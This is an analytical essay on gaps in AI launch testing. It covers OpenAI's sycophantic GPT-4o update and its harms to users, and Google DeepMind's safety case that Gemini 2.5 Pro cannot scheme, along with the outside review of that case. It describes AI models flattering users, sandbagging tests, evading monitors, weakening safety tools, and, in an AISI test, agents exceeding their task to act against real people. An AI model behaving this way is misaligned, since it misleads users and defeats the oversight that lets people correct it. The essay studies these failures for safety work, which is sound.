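### Known to researchers, missing from the launch list

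A researcher had named the risk of "sycophant models" by 2021, and Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written guidance on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The company also had researchers studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work hadn't become part of the launch process.

The failure was therefore well known to the field, but it counts as an unlisted failure mode here because it was missing from the list OpenAI used to judge the update. Guidance is close to what Haddon-Cave called paper safety when no launch test checks whether the model follows it.

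The two kinds of gap need different remedies. A company can find a failure that nobody in the field has thought of only through open-ended searching or experience, but it can find one that is merely missing from a decision list by comparing documents. Someone at OpenAI could have gone through the Model Spec and checked, for each behavior it discourages, whether any launch test would give a bad result if the model behaved that way. They would have found no such test for sycophancy.

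Measuring a failure isn't enough either. Before this episode, OpenAI had some tests for deception and hallucination (making things up), but it used them mainly to track progress, and they generally didn't block a launch. A bad score on a sycophancy test might not have blocked this one.

Monitoring after launch had a similar gap. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team that investigated misuse of ChatGPT looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In March 2025, a month before the update, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

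### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also promised to:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let some users try certain updates early and give direct feedback
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations

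OpenAI had also said that it would give long-term satisfaction more weight in feedback. It trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a reward signal designed specifically to reduce sycophancy, according to the system card as summarized in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026).

The new evaluations test for sycophancy. The promise to block a launch on qualitative evidence is more general, because a tester can object to a model without knowing which item on a list it fails.

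Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's immediate repair was to go back to a version from late March, called GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote publicly that the last couple of updates had been too flattering. The company didn't want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding over the version before it.

### Harm to users

HH was available for only a few days, so most of the evidence of harm concerns GPT-4o more generally. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One man came to believe that he was living in a simulated reality, and another that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. These cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT.

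The evidence that sycophancy causes milder harm is better. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarizes experiments with 2,405 people that Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford published in *Science* in March 2026. After one conversation with a flattering AI about a personal conflict, people were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologized or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Yet participants trusted the flattering AI more and were more eager to use it again, so a company that measured only satisfaction would have recorded this harm as an improvement.

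Serious harm is also too rare for a small test to reveal. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though not necessarily because of ChatGPT. At that rate, a test group of 10,000 people would include about seven such users. If an update raised the number to ten, testers who were counting these cases still couldn't easily tell the increase from chance.

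Courts have yet to settle whether OpenAI is liable. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. In October, eight state attorneys general filed their own suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that in December the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

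### Sycophancy scores in 2026

*Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, an essay by someone who used to work on tests for AI misbehavior, discusses what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. The answer depends heavily on the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used simple questions to test, for example, whether a model takes back a correct answer when the user objects, and found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, question type and prompting method. But in a second test, one of the same models, Claude Haiku 4.5, with ordinary prompting, offered emotional validation in 80% of its answers to people seeking advice, compared with 30% for human answers. These figures are rough because the second test used only ten prompts. Still, a developer who ran only the easy test could conclude that it had covered sycophancy and miss the kind that affects people asking for personal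 advice.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) used a harder test, in which a simulated user presses a claim over five messages. For example, a team leader might insist, with no new evidence, that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model fails if it gives in, but it should change its mind if the user produces a message in which the colleague admits doing so.

Among eight current models, failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred one that another model had failed, so these aren't rates for ordinary conversations. A single clause can also make an answer fail. But the results show that sycophancy remains easy to provoke.

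Sycophancy may even be getting worse. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports on a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown, including sycophancy.

Reducing sycophancy can also create a different fault. Pulipaka and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an instruction to put accuracy first:

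| GPT-6 Astra | Gave in to the user or flattered them | Was cold or mishandled the user's feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| With the instruction | 3.1% | 15.5% |

A developer whose list included sycophancy but not coldness would have recorded a great success. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a paper in *Nature* on the reverse problem, in which training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

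OpenAI has faced this trade-off. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A sycophancy test can stop a repeat of HH, but a target like this favors any update that keeps people coming back, including one with a fault that nobody has a test for yet. For such a fault, the promise to let testers' doubts block a launch matters more than the new test.

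## Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro and its outside review

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the company's leading model, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. They tried to explain why passing their tests would make a model safe from this kind of harm, an explanation that a set of launch tests, like the one OpenAI used for its GPT-4o update, doesn't provide.

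Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro uses an inability argument, in which developers try to show that a model couldn't cause the harm in question even if it had bad goals. They then don't have to prove that the model's goals are good, which nobody yet knows how to do.

### Two abilities

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe an argument with two steps:

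1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if both steps are true. Phuong and colleagues supported the second step with tests and the first mainly with an analogy. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need the stealth of those few people to do the same.

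Requiring two abilities gives the argument a wide margin only if its first step is right. Suppose the developers are 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks situational awareness. If the two judgments are independent, there is only a 1% chance that the model has both. But if there is also a 20% chance that the first step is wrong, the whole argument has only about a 79% chance of being sound, and more tests of the model's abilities can't raise that figure above 80%.

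This is a coverage argument whose list consists of routes to severe harm. In fault-tree terms, Phuong and colleagues put the two abilities under an AND gate and claimed that every route passes through it, so they didn't have to examine each route separately. The completeness premise is false if even one route doesn't require both abilities.

### Sixteen tests

Phuong and colleagues used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and published them for others to use. The stealth tests included tasks about concealing an action, getting past a monitor, planning over a long period and influencing people's decisions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the hardest stealth tests, though few people had taken those tests and their scores varied a lot. It also generally failed the situational awareness tests.

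The result of the influence test was less reassuring. Barrett and colleagues note that current models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected.

The reviewers also counted only about three distinct tests among the eleven awareness tests. In nine of the eleven, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two concerned a broken tool and information in log files.

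The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the number of independent tests. Suppose a model with situational awareness would still fail each test half the time, perhaps because it uses tools poorly. It would fail all of eleven independent tests about once in 2,000 tries, but all of three about once in eight.

### Six reviewers and twenty defeaters

The review team's six members each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Their only contact with Google DeepMind was a clarification of the main claim at the start and comments on a draft near the end.

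They used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, which aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion. To reach it, reviewers look for defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a route to severe harm that needs no stealth. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the claim is true. Sandbagging is an example, because a model that deliberately did badly on the tests would produce the same results as one that lacked the abilities.

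Safety case writers can answer a defeater with new evidence or narrow the claim so that the defeater no longer applies. Otherwise, they have to assess the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable.

Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters, ten of which Phuong and colleagues had already raised. Phuong and colleagues had acknowledged, for example, that an AI may act faster than people can check, and that a company may save money by overseeing AI less closely than it oversees employees. They deserve credit for publishing so many doubts about their own argument, but they responded to those doubts mainly by saying they expected the case to hold in the near future. They didn't estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable.

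The reviewers called the case clearly presented and its tests thoughtful. They found it unusually explicit compared with what most developers publish, and they attributed its gaps to the state of the field rather than to Google DeepMind. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which would be harsh if it was only research.

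The team had noticed many of the problems on a first reading, and the more experienced members found more of them. A few experienced readers could probably find the main gaps in a case like this within days. The team spent part of its four person-months reconstructing information that the developer could have supplied, such as a description of the system and its oversight.

### What the tests support

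Barrett and colleagues rated the evidence by asking how much more likely the test results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They gave the ratings in words because numbers would have been too subjective.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming would need | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on them | Moderate |
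| It lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| It failed the awareness tests | Moderate |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| It lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

The support is moderate for claims about the tests themselves and mostly weak for claims about what the model could do in real use, partly because the tests mainly examined the model by itself. In use, a model may also have tools, a memory of earlier sessions and instructions that describe the company using it. These could give it information that it would have failed to find in a test.

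The reviewers also doubt that behavioral tests alone could ever be enough for a system that can cause severe harm. Safety engineers often require a failure probability of about one in a billion for such systems. By the rule of three, supporting that limit would take three billion tests without a failure.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The first step of the argument relies on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues offer two main counterexamples. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and the reviewers cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the United Kingdom alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over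 $460 million.

Phuong and colleagues hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers counted harm as severe if a single incident cost more than $1 billion, killed more than 100 people or injured thousands. Knight Capital's loss falls below this threshold, but the CrowdStrike outage exceeds it and so refutes the claim about people under ordinary oversight, at least as worded.

However, both cases were accidents, so they don't show that someone could deliberately cause severe harm without hiding what they were doing. But they show that ordinary checks sometimes let a disastrous change through, and checks that miss an accidental fault might also miss a deliberate one.

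How much this matters depends partly on what a company does when it catches a dangerous change. Suppose its checks stop 99% of such changes, and a misaligned model attempts one each week. If staff investigate the first one they catch and withdraw the model, the model has about a 1% chance of ever succeeding. If they treat each one as an ordinary bug and keep using the model, it has about a 41% chance of succeeding within a year. A model would therefore need great stealth to do severe harm at a company that withdraws it after the first catch, much more than at one that keeps using it.

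The reviewers mention a more relevant example only in an appendix. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after a trader concealed unauthorized bets. The trader acted deliberately and had to hide the bets, but was a fairly junior employee and managed it under ordinary oversight. This suggests that Phuong and colleagues set the required level of stealth too high. If a lower level is enough, showing that a model lacks the highest level doesn't show that it is safe.

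### Routes around the gate

The main claim in the argument's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". This claim doesn't mention scheming, so it is much broader than the argument in the text. Barrett and colleagues worked out four routes to severe harm and asked which abilities each would need.

| Route | Situational awareness | Stealth | Plausibility, in the reviewers' judgment |
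|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safety tools that people will use on later models | Probably needed | Helpful | Low to moderate, but rising |
| Staff rely on AI until they no longer understand their own systems | Not needed | Not needed | High if oversight is poor |
| A misaligned model causes harm directly | Needed, but less than the case assumes | Needed, but less than the case assumes | Low to fairly high, depending on the harm |
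| An employee gives a model too much access by mistake | Helpful | Helpful | Moderate |

The plausibility ratings come from the team's own discussions and are best read as informed guesses. The second and fourth routes don't require scheming, so they contradict the broad claim but not one restricted to scheming. The first and third are more serious problems for the safety case because they involve a model that schemes with less ability than Phuong and colleagues say it would need.

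Something resembling the fourth route has since happened. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity test in which the institute gave agents internet access. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

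The reviewers recommended narrowing the main claim or adding arguments for the other routes. They also wanted developers to show that the model lacks both abilities rather than at least one, since either might be enough in some situations. This would be harder to show. If developers are 90% confident in each inability and the two are independent, they can be 81% confident that the model lacks both, compared with 99% that it lacks at least one.

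Google DeepMind's wider safety framework has a similar gap. It sorts risks into misuse, AI research and misalignment, but the reviewers point out that these categories omit combinations, such as a person misusing a model that also has goals of its own. There are four possible combinations (three pairs and all three together), and a company could judge a model safe in each category without examining any of them.

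### Hazards that appear after training

Phuong and colleagues described three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. Barrett and colleagues called this a useful start but found no hazard log and no argument that the list was complete.

Feakins and colleagues think this is a common fault in safety cases for frontier AI. They say developers test a finished model, find no serious problem and conclude that it is safe to release. Aircraft engineers also run tests, such as checking what happens when a bird hits an engine, but they base their case for safety mainly on decisions they made throughout the design. For a language model, such decisions could include removing dangerous material from the training data, or rejecting a design whose reasoning people can't read.

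AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. A safety case that developers write just before release would come too late to address those risks.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers can't feasibly list every hazard before deploying an AI system, because many of a model's abilities appear only in tests that resemble real use. They would judge a safety case by how well it can be revised, rather than by whether it was once exhaustive. Its main claim would cover a stated use under stated controls. Developers would explain and fix each hazard they discovered, estimate the remaining risk and say in advance which changes would require a new assessment.

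Feakins and colleagues want hazard analysis to continue throughout a system's life, which doesn't require a finished list at the start, and Lee and colleagues still want developers to look for hazards. A company could follow both recommendations by opening a hazard log before training and updating it until it retires the model.

They differ more on how much design decisions can prove. An engineer can calculate fairly well how a thicker blade will behave in an engine, but nobody can calculate from a training set what a model will be able to do. Lee and colleagues seem right about this. But revising a safety case doesn't undo harm, so developers need a reasonably good list before they take an irreversible risk. Revision is also still more often promised than done. Of the 112 studies Lee and colleagues reviewed, most of them about AI, at most 10% linked safety claims to monitoring and decisions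 after release.

### Safety cases or risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, doubts that safety cases should be companies' main way of being open about risk. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt (2025) argues that writing a safety case requires researchers to argue that a model is safe, an objection close to Leveson's. He thinks the effect would be worse at an AI company, because the company probably wouldn't stop if it failed to make a good case, and its staff would feel pressure to make it look good.

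He would prefer a risk report that collects the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and the views of employees. It wouldn't need to reach a conclusion about the level of risk.

Greenblatt also presents the main counterargument, that developers should have to show a model is safe before they go ahead. If companies can hide unfavorable evidence or avoid looking for it, people may take a report that finds no compelling evidence of danger as permission. He agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers, but expects that emphasizing safety cases would mostly produce bad ones. He also doubts that anyone would take strong action just because a developer failed to demonstrate safety. As a compromise, he suggests including a safety case in the risk report, where others can criticize it.

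The Gemini case gives his view mixed support. It argues for safety and still lists ten reasons why it might be wrong, so the format didn't prevent candor. But it leaves those doubts unresolved, and its main claim is stronger than its evidence.

A risk report doesn't solve the completeness problem either. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on Anthropic's first risk report, finds some risks conspicuously missing from the report's 104 pages. The essay proposes adding a section called "Risks Not Considered", in which the company would explain each omission, sometimes in a sentence or two. This would take little effort and would let readers tell whether the company had judged a risk to be small or had never considered it.

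Working on a real system can also reveal what a hypothetical argument misses. Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes this in his talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, about a case that addressed one route to harm at a time. His team had earlier written detailed cases for imaginary future models, and he recalls that their focus changed dramatically when they had to establish what security and evidence they actually had for current models.

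### Four months

Phuong and colleagues limited their safety case to Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors within four months. If that period began when they published the paper, it ended in September 2025, seven months before the review came out.

A time limit is sensible, but Barrett and colleagues point out that this one wasn't tied to anything measurable. Ordinary product development also tends to undermine the argument, because it improves some of the abilities that the case says are missing. An assistant is more useful if it understands its situation, plans well and can tell what other people are thinking. The tests may also become unreliable, since a sufficiently stealthy model could hide its abilities during a test of stealth.

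Google DeepMind tries to allow for improvement in its models by setting alert thresholds below the level of ability it considers critical. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical level. Suppose the critical level is 80 points on some test, the alert threshold is 50 and new models gain five points a month. If a model scores just under 50, its successors would take about six months to reach the critical level. If progress doubled to ten points a month, they would take only three months, and testing every four months would be too infrequent.

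A doubling is realistic. In November 2026, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Oversight may be getting harder at the same time. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

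A safety case can also stop applying when people use the model in a new setting. In their later paper on understanding, Barrett and colleagues imagined a robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its products. They started from the Gemini case but had to withdraw its assumption about oversight. They concluded that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, which the customers could build into a case for their own product, but frontier developers don't currently provide one.

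### Assessors inside the companies

The reviewers of the Gemini case worked almost entirely from published documents. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. They also didn't know which tools the model could use or who could shut it down. Greenblatt had proposed that an independent group work inside a company to write its risk report, ideally with the same access as employees.

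Two companies have since adopted something similar. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

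Assessors with this kind of access are much better placed to check a premise like the one about ordinary oversight. Depending on their scope, they could find out who reviews a model's work, how often reviewers catch planted errors and how quickly staff can withdraw the model's access. They could also compare a company's published claims with its internal records. METR did this in November, using internal data to judge Anthropic's pace of progress, and concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

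Outside readers still can't check all of this work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. A fixed scope also limits which routes to harm an assessor can investigate. If OpenAI and an assessor agree to examine only scheming, for example, the assessor may never look at what happens when an employee gives a model too much access.
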